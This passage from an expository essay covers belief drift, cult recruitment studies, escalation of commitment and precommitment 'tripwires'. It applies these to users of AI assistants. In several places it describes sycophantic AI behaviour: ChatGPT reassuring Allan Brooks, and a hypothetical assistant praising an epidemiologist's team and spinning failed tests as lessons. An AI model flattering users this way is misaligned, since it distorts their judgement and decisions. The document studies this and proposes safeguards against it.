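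Both of these books report few lasting converts, though writers on cults often cite them to show how powerful thought reform is. Most of the Westerners in Lifton's study had confessed to crimes they had not committed, but only a few still held their captors' views after release. They had also been held in prison, unlike the guests at the London workshops.

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether people who agreed to a small request would then agree to a larger one without being forced. They telephoned some housewives in California and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked these women, and others they had not called before, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. In a second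 experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. When this was the first request, 17% of people agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving two weeks before.

This became known as the foot-in-the-door effect, and later studies mostly found it much weaker. Expressed as correlations, Freedman and Fraser's two results are roughly 0.3 and 0.6. In a 1984 meta-analysis, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found an average between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the conditions. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a rise in agreement from 42.5% to 57.5% of people, which would matter to a recruiter who approaches thousands of people but falls far short of control over any one of them.

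The experiments also measured what people agreed to do, which can differ from what they believe. Freedman and Fraser suggested that the two are linked because someone who agrees to a small request may start to see herself as the kind of person who does such things, which makes the next request look smaller. The epidemiologist might similarly lower her standards if she compares each weak study only with the last one she accepted, rather than with the standards she held in January.

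### The dispute over brainwashing

Opponents of the church told parents that its techniques were almost impossible to resist or reverse. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) argues that her figures refute the opponents' claim, since 90% of guests resisted and most of those who joined left voluntarily within two years. Forced deprogramming may even have backfired, since she says kidnapped members frequently went back more fanatical than before. Her figures suggest that most would eventually have left without it.

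Her figures are consistent with a weaker claim, that the workshops strongly affected a minority. Critics pointed out that 4% is a high yield for a process that begins with one weekend and ends with people giving up their jobs. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in the 1990s that brainwashing explains how groups keep members, by making it very hard to leave, not how they recruit them. On this view, the guests who went home after a weekend provide little evidence about what happened to those who stayed.

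The timing of departures seems at first to support the critics. If Galanter's guests left at a steady rate within each period, about 46% of those present left on each of the first two days and about 6% on each day after that. Barker's converts may have shown the same pattern over a longer time. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, 5% of workshop guests were still full-time members after one year. If that is right, half the joiners left in the first year and only a fifth of those remaining left in the second.

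A workshop that gradually gained influence over its guests would produce this pattern, but so would one whose influence never grew. Suppose 80% of guests dislike the place and have an 80% chance of leaving on any given day, while the other 20% are content and have a 5% chance. Even if nobody changed their mind, the share of remaining guests who leave each day would fall from 65% on the first day to 8% on the fourth, because the unhappy guests go first. The same problem affects surveys of people who have used an AI assistant for years. They may think alike because it changed them, or because people who thought otherwise stopped using it.

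Comparisons between those who stayed and those who left are more informative. In her book, Barker reported that the guests who looked most suggestible generally did not join, or joined and soon left. This would be surprising if the workshops worked by overpowering weak minds. Galanter compared the nine people who joined with the 21 who left late. Both groups had come to like the church's members and accept its teaching about as much, but the late leavers felt closer to people outside the church. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but outside ties may protect people even after their beliefs have begun to change.

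Almost none of the converts would have joined a Korean religion without meeting its recruiters, so the workshops clearly caused the change in some sense. But a good university also turns people into something they would not otherwise have become. Barker thinks the church attracted recruits by meeting a need they already had, or that members could easily persuade them they had, and that its religious teaching drew more of them than outsiders realised. The two sides were arguing roughly about whether the need existed beforehand or the recruiters created it.

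Much of the dispute was about whether converts chose freely, but belief drift depends on whether the evidence justified the change in belief. The hosts would have welcomed and complimented guests whether or not Moon was the Messiah, so their friendliness was not evidence that he was. A guest who became more confident in that claim because of the friendliness had drifted, even if he freely chose to stay.

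### What members and former members noticed

The anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti went to Camp K for three days under a false identity, expecting to find brainwashing. She reports in *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984) that she saw none of the techniques she had expected, yet the members influenced her through subtle and powerful socialisation. She noticed the influence, but she had come looking for it and left after a weekend. Someone checking only for dramatic techniques might have concluded that there was no influence.

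Members told Barker that they had joined freely. Some had doubts but almost nobody to tell, because they regarded outsiders as satanic and another member might feel obliged to report them to the leaders. Barker fit neither group, so members could talk to her in ways they could not with anyone else. If many members kept quiet for this reason, each would have seen a group that seemed to have no doubts and may have taken his own for a personal failing.

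Stuart Wright's *Leaving Cults* (1987) compared 45 people who had voluntarily left three such groups, including the Unification Church, with 45 who had stayed. Events before departure included time away from the group, a close relationship with one other person, leaders not living up to their own teaching, and promised changes in the world not arriving. Time away and a close relationship both gave people a chance to voice private reservations. Wright's interviews cannot show whether these two experiences caused the doubt, because members who already have doubts may look for outside company.

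These accounts are also retrospective, and the recall experiments suggest that former members would reconstruct their old beliefs from their new ones. When Wright asked his leavers about their time in the group, 67% said they were wiser for the experience and only 9% said they had been duped or brainwashed. Trudy Solomon's 1981 survey of 100 former Unification Church members found that those who had gone through deprogramming, or had contact with the church's organised opponents, were more likely to describe themselves as brainwashed. The deprogrammers may have taught them that description, or families may have hired deprogrammers for the members who were most deeply involved.

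Listeners can also press people to give the account they want to hear. Barker once attended a meeting of FAIR, a British group for relatives of converts, where four former members said they had liked the ideology and the people, then grown disillusioned or wanted to move on. The audience pressed them to say that they had been brainwashed. When the chair asked if they had anything helpful to tell anxious relatives, a woman stood up and shouted, "We don't want to hear this." Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that the brainwashing account suits nearly everyone except current members, because it relieves families and former members of responsibility. Current members have the opposite incentive, since saying they chose freely reflects well on them.

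### The reassessment of *When Prophecy Fails*

Keeping track of predictions would be a poor defence against drift if failed predictions made people believe more strongly. The usual evidence for this effect comes from a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who announced that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under cover. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no flood came, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before.

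*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that this account is badly wrong. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Martin's main followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, had published her prophecy in a UFO magazine, announced a book and sent her messages to flying-saucer clubs. After the prophecy failed, the group broke up. Martin told another magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

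The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they described. Members believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had special spiritual standing. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

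One observer introduced herself with an invented dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and she played up the flood when she saw how much members liked it. Martin took the story as independent confirmation, although the group's own reactions had shaped it. Allan Brooks made a similar mistake when he asked a second chatbot a leading question and took the answer it prompted as support for his theory.

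Kelly's evidence about recruitment and the group's collapse is stronger than his evidence about private belief. Martin's remark to the magazine might have been an honest change of mind, an attempt to save face or a revised memory of what she had expected. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the leaders' wider belief in UFOs deepened despite the prophecy's failure. Kelly answers that Festinger and his colleagues' claim was about the specific prophecy, which nobody went on promoting.

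QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) includes a reply from the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones. They say that thousands of later experiments support Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and that the theory never predicted that disproof always strengthens belief. In one experiment they cite, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later expressed stronger belief in his divinity. Disproof may therefore sometimes strengthen belief, but the Martin group is not evidence of this.

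Studies of other groups suggest that failed predictions usually weaken them. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost members, conviction and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predictions failed. Kelly adds that reviews which found groups surviving failure suffer from survivorship bias, because a group that has dissolved is harder to study. This is fairly good news for people who write down predictions, provided the predictions are as definite as a flood on a named day, since a vague belief, such as that an additive "probably contributes" to disease, can survive almost any result.

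### How far workshops resemble AI use

An AI user is much less isolated than a workshop guest, who for days met almost nobody except members and other guests. The epidemiologist still has colleagues and a family, but the assistant may be the only one she talks to about a narrow question. Brooks came close to a guest's isolation when he spent more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT. Galanter's late leavers suggest that it might be worth recording both what the epidemiologist believes about the additive and how many people she discusses it with.

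Of the workshop techniques, flattery has the closest parallel in AI interaction. The church's hosts praised all their guests to lead them to the same doctrine, whereas a sycophantic assistant praises whatever view each user already holds. The assistant's flattery is also harder to discount, because a user normally sees only her own conversation, while workshop guests could see the hosts admiring everyone else.

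Group pressure is mostly missing from conversations with an AI assistant. The assistant cannot report a user's doubts to a leader, and she can close the window without losing her friends, her home or her work. Pressure could return if everyone in her laboratory used the same assistant, because their agreement would look like the judgement of several people when much of it came from one source. Martin was misled in a similar way when she counted the observers among her converts.

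The workshops differ most clearly from AI interaction in how they asked for commitment. Recruiters asked guests to come for the weekend, then to stay for the week, then to move in, and guests could refuse at each stage. Nine in ten eventually did, though many of them may by then have liked the people and partly accepted the teaching. An assistant never asks the epidemiologist to join anything, so she can move from 50% to 80% without ever having to decide whether to continue. The high refusal rate at the workshops is therefore little reason to expect that she would stop.

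## Staw's investment experiment and escalation of commitment

Workshop guests could leave at each stage without admitting that they had been wrong, but stopping is harder when it means giving up on one's own earlier decision. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw found that business students gave more money to a failing division of a company if they had originally chosen to fund it themselves. Researchers use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it or defended it.

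Staw gave 240 students the case of a company with falling profits. Some played the executive who had to give $10 million of research money to either the consumer or the industrial products division. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between them. The other students made only the second decision, after reading that a previous executive had made the first. Staw decided at random whether the division that got the $10 million had recovered or kept losing money.

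The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that students then gave to that division.

| Who made the first decision | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| A previous executive | $8.35 million | $8.43 million |

Bad news raised the allocation by $3.89 million among students who had made the first decision, and only $0.08 million among those who had inherited it. The $3.81 million difference is the interaction between responsibility and bad news.

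No student could have detected this by examining their own decision. Someone who gave $13 million to a struggling division could reasonably say that it needed the money, and nothing in the case proved otherwise. Only a comparison between the groups revealed the pattern. Staw measured spending, not belief, so some students may have judged the division's prospects accurately and funded it anyway.

### Why people persist

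Staw himself attributed the result to self-justification. Cutting off the division would have meant admitting a mistake, whereas investing more might still prove the first decision right. This explanation fits the interaction well, because only students who had made the first decision and then received bad news had anything to justify.

Another explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue because they have already spent money they cannot recover. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people whether to spend a final $1 million on a plane that radar could not detect, although a competitor had a better one. About 85% said yes if the company had already spent $9 million, compared with 17% if it had spent nothing. But the students in Staw's experiment who inherited the first decision also knew about the first $10 million, so sunk cost alone cannot explain why they behaved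 differently from the students who had made that decision themselves.

The loss-framing explanation is based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people take risks. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and stopping a project makes its loss certain. This explanation also applies to someone who inherits a project, though perhaps less strongly, since the loss may feel like somebody else's.

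People may also persist because others reward them for it. In experiments with 2,754 US adults, Umphres (2020) found that others saw people who kept investing after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. Without the earlier investment, the pattern reversed. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) concluded that people who escalate are both trusted and trustworthy. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity*, found that escalation faded when there was no audience or obligation to others. A team leader could therefore benefit from persisting with a project that she privately expects to fail.

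Persisting can also be the right decision. Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that many supposed cases of escalation involve ambiguous feedback, and that people who continue may be waiting for better information. Research can take longer than five years to produce returns, so a student who allocated $13 million wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Bowen's argument doesn't explain the interaction, though, because both groups saw the same five years of results.

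The groups also differed in their preferences. Students who made the first decision had picked the division they preferred, while many of those who inherited it would have picked the other one. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that this difference, rather than a need for self-justification, accounts for much of the effect of responsibility. Their explanation fits Staw's results less easily, because when the news was good, students who had chosen a division gave it only slightly more money than the inheritors did.

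### The meta-analysis and the replications

Dustin Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies in a 2012 meta-analysis and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent money and time. Such reviews can overstate an effect if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Repeats of the original experiment are a useful check on this, and their results are mixed.

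The clearest failure to replicate Staw's result is Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. They gave Staw's case to Polish-speaking participants and analysed answers from 365 of them. People gave more money to divisions that were doing well, regardless of who had made the first decision. The interaction between who had made that decision and whether the news was good or bad explained essentially none of the variation in allocations (partial eta squared of 0.000), while the news alone explained 1.6%. People who were better with numbers or more reflective were no less likely to escalate.

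However, Staw had asked the students who made the first decision to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this step out, partly because writing a justification could improve people's memory of the case. If defending a decision in writing helps commit people to it, the replication removed part of the cause of escalation.

The preregistered study *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported Staw's result. Earlier findings were also mixed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation even among people who had made the first decision and received bad news. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that escalation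 can occur without them.

Escalation therefore seems to occur in some settings, but not dependably enough to assume that a particular team is doing it. If a team chose its own project and has had bad results, that is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish that the team is escalating.

### What reduces escalation

Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in 1992, each based on an explanation of why people escalate. Three of them reduced commitment to a losing course of action: setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if results fell short, judging people on how they made a decision rather than how it turned out, and making failure less threatening to the decision-maker's self-image.

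The evidence for reducing the threat is weaker than the evidence for the idea behind it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, had tried something similar with 123 employees of an engineering firm, and it backfired. The employees imagined running a division that had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a customer, who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Some read that they had approved the budget themselves, and others that a predecessor had. The feedback described the judgement of whoever had approved it as either good or poor.

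| Who approved the budget, and the feedback | Chose to continue | Average lowest chance of success they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The employee, good judgement | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29% |
| The employee, poor judgement | 9 of 29 (31%) | 49% |
| A predecessor, good judgement | 11 of 28 (39%) | 41% |
| A predecessor, poor judgement | 15 of 30 (50%) | 40% |

Among employees who had supposedly approved the budget, praise more than doubled the share who continued. Those who were praised also saw less risk in spending more, perhaps because they took praise for the decision as a sign that the project was sound. Telling people that a failure doesn't reflect on their ability may not have this effect, which could explain why Simonson and Staw found the opposite. Barton and colleagues changed the wording of the options along with the feedback. The praised group could "save" $40,000 by stopping, while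 the criticised group had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. Loss framing should make people more willing to gamble, but the employees who read the second wording gambled less.

The right decision depends only on the money still to be spent. A 20% chance of recovering $100,000 is worth $20,000 on average, half the $40,000 cost of continuing. Continuing breaks even when the chance is 40%. Praised employees were willing to continue at chances well below that. Harsh feedback reduced escalation but overcorrected it, since criticised employees would on average have rejected some gambles worth taking.

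Deciding in advance to deliberate at a critical point can also help. Doerflinger et al. (2017) found that such plans made people less likely to stick with a failing course in three experiments, one using a standard escalation task and two based on poker. A plan of this kind resembles a tripwire, except that it only requires people to think, not to stop.

Experience has a less predictable effect. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) reports two experiments with innovation managers, involving 302 people in total. Some managers became more willing to stop their next project after persisting too long with a bad one, but others became more likely to escalate after dropping a promising one. An organisation that mainly remembers the projects it abandoned too early may therefore be slow to abandon others.

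### Giving the second decision to someone else

In Staw's experiment, students who inherited the case gave the failing division $4.64 million less than students who had chosen that division themselves, which suggests that a new decision-maker could help. The evidence from the engineering firm is weaker. Across both kinds of feedback, 45% of employees who took over from a predecessor continued, compared with 50% of those who had approved the budget themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

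But the lowest chance of success that successors would accept averaged 40% and 41%, almost exactly the break-even point, whether the feedback was good or bad. Replacing the decision-maker seems to have removed the influence of praise and blame. Some successors were still unreliable, however. Individual answers varied widely, and nearly half took a gamble worth only half its price.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw, lists a 2022 study by Thomas Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation, and classes the outcome as mixed. Replacing the decision-maker can fail to reduce escalation for at least two reasons. First, people are sometimes influenced by other people's sunk costs. In research that Białek and colleagues describe, people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put effort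 and money into it. Second, if preference explains much of escalation, a successor who would have chosen the same project will not be much more detached than the person who chose it. A colleague who uses the same AI assistant may well share that preference.

### Escalation in AI systems and with AI advice

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to an AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini. When the model had made the first decision itself, it gave the division an average of $14.41 million after good news and $4.65 million after bad. It gave similar amounts when it inherited the decision. Acting as an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division in 500 trials. This is limited evidence that the model resists escalation, because it endorsed reinvestment in a successful division only 5.6% of the time.

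How much the model escalated depended heavily on the setting. Barkett and colleagues told the model to play an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The stock options gave the character a selfish reason to favor the division, so this is not a pure case of escalation. When two copies of the model deliberated as equals, the reported rate of escalation was 99.2%, compared with 46.2% when one only advised the other. However, the published averages for that experiment are inconsistent, and it had no comparison condition with good news.

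Later work found little escalation from sunk costs alone in AI models. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), earlier spending had no effect on the open model gpt-oss-120B, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on Arkes and Blumer's task, and Jev rejected the investment all 2,000 times. But earlier spending raised the average probability it assigned to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%, a shift that its yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown.

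No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether advice from an AI leads people to invest more in their own failing projects. The nearest study is Kockum (2025), *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control*, a thesis based on interviews with 22 project managers who used AI as an early-warning system. Kockum proposes a "Wait Effect" to explain why some managers escalated their commitment while using it and an "Override AI bias" to explain why others pulled back. Because the evidence comes from interviews, it cannot show that AI caused these patterns.

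Experiments on other decisions suggest that chatbots can improve or worsen them. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds, one strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30.

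The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They asked 1,500 people which way they leaned on various economic decisions, then let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together and improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than they were without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. However, their participants had held their leanings for only a few minutes, and had not spent months on them or defended them to a boss.

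### A team four months into a project

Suppose the epidemiologist's team has spent four months looking for a blood marker of exposure to the additive because its assistant recommended it. Two of three pilot tests have failed. The team can spend the next four months on the marker or on analysing existing patient data.

| Fact | Does it bear on continuing? |
|---|---|
| Two pilot tests failed | Yes, because they lower the chance of success |
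| The team has already built the equipment it needs | Yes, because the remaining work is cheaper |
| New patient data has become available | Yes, because the alternative has improved |
| The team has spent four months | No, because it cannot get them back either way |
| The assistant recommended the marker | Hardly, because it did so before the pilot tests |
| The epidemiologist promised her department a marker | Not on whether the marker will work, though breaking the promise may have a cost |

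Suppose the marker now has a 20% chance of working and would be worth 10 points to the team if it did. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If the patient data has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 6 points, switching is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, so the team should switch.

Now suppose that a two-week test on stored blood samples would settle whether the marker can work. If it can, the team finishes it in the remaining three and a half months. If it can't, the team switches, and the lost time reduces the value of the patient data from 3.6 to 3.15. Testing first is worth

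0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.15 = 4.52

Two more weeks are therefore a good investment, even though four more months are not. The argument that information is still coming in is sound here, but it becomes an excuse if the test fails and the team uses it to ask for another two weeks. The team should write down before the test what result would make it stop.

The assistant could add to the pressure if the epidemiologist asks it to draft a request for a four-month extension. It will probably describe the failed tests as valuable lessons and the equipment as a strong foundation. Like ChatGPT's reassurances to Brooks, such a draft is little evidence that the marker works. But if she edits it, signs it and sends it to her department, she will have defended the project in her own name. The autocomplete experiments suggest that her opinion could also move towards what she has written. If she drafts the request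 in the conversation where the assistant first recommended the marker, that recommendation may shape the draft. And if the assistant praises her team's judgement, it gives the kind of feedback that made the engineering firm's employees more likely to continue.

The assistant's role could also make stopping easier, because a team that can blame the assistant for the original idea should have less to justify. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. The epidemiologist can at least write down her estimate of the marker's chances before she asks for a draft, then ask for an equally strong case for stopping based on the same facts. If her estimate rises after she reads only the case for continuing, and no new result has arrived, she should return to her original estimate.

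## Savings contracts, stop-loss orders and the design of tripwires

A stopping point that people write down in advance helps only if they still obey it when they reach it. Economists have studied this problem through precommitment devices, arrangements in which people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. In three field experiments in the Philippines, a fair number of people accepted such restrictions and the average results were good, but at least half of those who signed up didn't follow through.

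### Locked savings and a deposit for smokers

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. The experiment offered 710 clients an account that paid ordinary interest but allowed no withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a contract offered to 781 smokers through the same bank. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

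In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested an account that committed people to regular deposits. Clients chose their own penalty, which went to charity if they fell three payments behind. John also offered some people a locked account like the one in the first experiment.

| Offer | Share who accepted | Average effect on everyone who got the offer | Share of accepters who didn't follow through |
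|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account | 28% | 411 pesos more in savings after a year | 50% paid in nothing after the opening deposit |
| Smokers' deposit contract | 11% | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more passed a surprise nicotine test after a year | 66% failed the six-month test |
| John's regular-deposit account | 27% | 429 pesos more in savings by the goal date | 55% defaulted |
| John's locked account | 42% | 148 pesos more in savings by the goal date | 79% paid in nothing after the opening deposit |

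A dollar was worth between 40 and 50 pesos, so these were small sums, though 429 pesos was about three days' wages for John's clients. The averages are also uncertain. The 411 pesos in the first experiment was an 81% rise in savings, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −70 to 890 pesos. A safer finding is that clients who got the offer were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have increased their savings at all.

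In the largest wave of the smoking experiment, 18% of the smokers who declined the contract passed the surprise test, compared with 14% of the control group. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from chance or from hearing the offer, rather than from the money at stake. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

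In John's study, most clients either stopped saving straight after opening the account or completed the plan in full. Bad luck, such as an illness or a lost job, would have interrupted people at every stage, so it probably does not explain why so many defaulted. Four in five clients had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed, which John suggests was too small to work.

Simple algebra shows how people could make this mistake. Suppose a client would gain c today by skipping a payment, and the payment would bring her a benefit b later. When the day comes she will weigh that later benefit at only a fraction β of its value, so with a penalty F she will pay only if

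βb + F ≥ c

When she signs, she expects the fraction to be β̂, so the smallest penalty that seems sufficient is c − β̂b. If she overrates her patience even slightly, that penalty is too low by (β̂ − β)b and will not make her pay. For example, if c is 100, b is 120, and she expects to weigh the benefit at 0.8, she will choose a penalty of 4. If the true fraction is 0.6, she needed a penalty of 28, so she will skip the payment and lose the 4 as well.

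John's data fit this explanation. Using a rough survey measure, she found that clients who were more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to open the regular-deposit account, but those who did open it chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

The epidemiologist could make the same mistake with a tripwire. She would set it before her assistant had persuaded her of anything, and if she underestimated how convincing the assistant would be, she might choose a rule as mild as "think it over for five minutes". If people respond to tripwires as they did to these accounts, a firm with voluntary tripwires would cover a minority of its staff, and many of those would have rules too weak to stop them.

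### Stop-loss orders

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell an investment automatically if its price falls to a set level. It can help counter the disposition effect, people's tendency to sell investments that have gained value and hold on to those that have lost it.

Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, had 72 people at a German university trade six invented assets over 30 rounds. One group bought and sold by hand. A second group could set upper and lower price limits at which the computer would sell for them. A third group set the same kinds of limits but only got a message when a price reached one, and had to decide for themselves whether to sell.

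People who traded by hand took 5.9% of their opportunities to sell at a loss, compared with 25.2% for people with automatic orders. People who got a message reminding them of their own plan took 5.0%, so the reminder had no visible benefit. Sales of winning assets hardly differed between the groups. Each group had only 24 people, but the gap between automatic orders and reminders is larger than chance would easily produce.

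The smoking experiment supports the same conclusion. Giné and colleagues gave another group of smokers wallet cards with pictures of harms such as a blackened lung. Nearly everyone accepted a card, but a year later only 6% said they were actively using it, and the cards had little detectable effect on quitting.

Participants in the trading experiment could change the limits on their automatic orders in any round, or buy an asset back at the same price straight after the computer sold it. Even these loose orders helped in the laboratory, but real traders with the same freedom often undid their own plans. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage that required them to set a loss limit and a gain limit on every position. Customers could move these limits until they triggered automatically.

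Of these traders, 46% usually planned to accept a small loss and hold out for a larger gain, setting the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit. Another 32% usually did the reverse. But once a position was losing money, traders most often responded by moving the loss limit further away, so the automatic order no longer enforced their original plan. On the median position, adjusted for borrowed money, the gain limit was initially 3.9 percentage points further from the purchase price than the loss limit. By the time the position closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

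Heimer and colleagues then ran experiments with a series of fair bets, in which a participant could double or lose 50 cents each round. Some participants first had to set limits they could not change, and 84% of those who went on to bet planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains. Participants who decided round by round were instead over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

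In another version, people could set limits and then ignore them. Most ignored them, yet people were just as willing to start betting as when the limits were binding. The limits had encouraged them to take the risk without protecting them from it. A laboratory with unenforced tripwires might likewise trust its assistant with more decisions than it would without any.

Sticking to the plan was not obviously better in every case. In the German experiment it usually was, because a falling price was evidence that an asset had a low chance of rising. But each of Heimer and colleagues' bets was fair, so people could expect the same average earnings whether they kept to their limits or broke them. The researchers had to run a separate study to support judging later behaviour against the first plan. Anyone who sets a tripwire on beliefs also needs a reason to give the earlier self any authority over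 the later one.

### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster made Homer's story of the Sirens the standard example of rational self-binding. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song but knows that it will make him steer towards them and die. So he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he asks to be released. The case seems easy because his judgement will fail only briefly and for a known reason, and he will be glad of the ropes afterwards.

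Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Parfit was mainly interested in whether the older man is still the person to whom she made the promise. The story also illustrates an objection to self-binding, since the older man might have been corrupted by comfort or might have learned something about farming, peasants and politics that the younger man didn't know.

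What each man will come to believe does not show whether he is right to bind himself, since the Sirens also promise that anyone who listens will sail home knowing more. Ulysses takes an outside view, because the goddess Circe has told him about the bones of earlier listeners piled up around the Sirens. The nobleman has no comparable record of what happens to young socialists who inherit land, only his own fear. His document also binds him for life, whereas Ulysses needs the ropes only until the ship has passed.

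The epidemiologist is somewhere between the two. She has a warning a little like Circe's from research on sycophancy, but plenty of people learn from using an assistant, as participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments did on average. A rule that sent her back from 80% to her January rating of 50% would be right only if the whole 30 points were overshoot, which she cannot know in advance. She also couldn't fully obey the rule, because she can't choose to find the evidence unconvincing, even if she writes down 50%.

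She can reasonably bind herself to a review. When the tripwire goes off, someone else examines why her view changed, and she takes no irreversible step until they have finished. If the reasons hold up, the review has taken only a few hours of her time, and she keeps the new view and records it as the next baseline. Any penalty should be for skipping the review, because a penalty for changing her mind would also punish her for changing it in response to a good trial.

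### Writing a tripwire for beliefs

The savings and trading experiments suggest that a tripwire needs a condition that other people can observe, with dates attached. The user has to set it before starting to use the assistant on the question, and someone else has to enforce it. The enforcer should preferably be someone who stayed out of the conversations and so wasn't influenced by them. The table gives three examples.

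| Condition | Record that another person can check | What happens next | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is up 20 points since the baseline, with no new outside evidence | Monthly ratings that a colleague keeps | The colleague reviews the reasons within a week | The assistant has found real studies but only on one side, so there is new evidence |
| She puts the same question to the assistant in a third wording | Conversation logs | She stops, and asks a person the question once, in neutral terms | The first answer was merely unclear |
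| She is about to take an irreversible step that only the assistant supports | The form, payment or submission | An administrator holds it until she supplies an independent source | Drift that never leads to such a step goes unnoticed |

For the first condition, the colleague has to compare each rating with the January baseline, not the previous month's rating. If the epidemiologist's confidence rises by five points a month, no single month's change will look alarming, but she will reach 70% in May and set off the tripwire two months before she reaches 80%.

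A threshold in percentage points also fails for anyone who starts out confident, since a person at 85% cannot rise by 20 points. A threshold based on odds works better. A move from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 2.3, so a similar rule would trigger whenever the odds more than double. For someone who began at 85%, that would happen at 92%. The rule should also apply to falls, because an assistant can talk people out of things they were right to believe.

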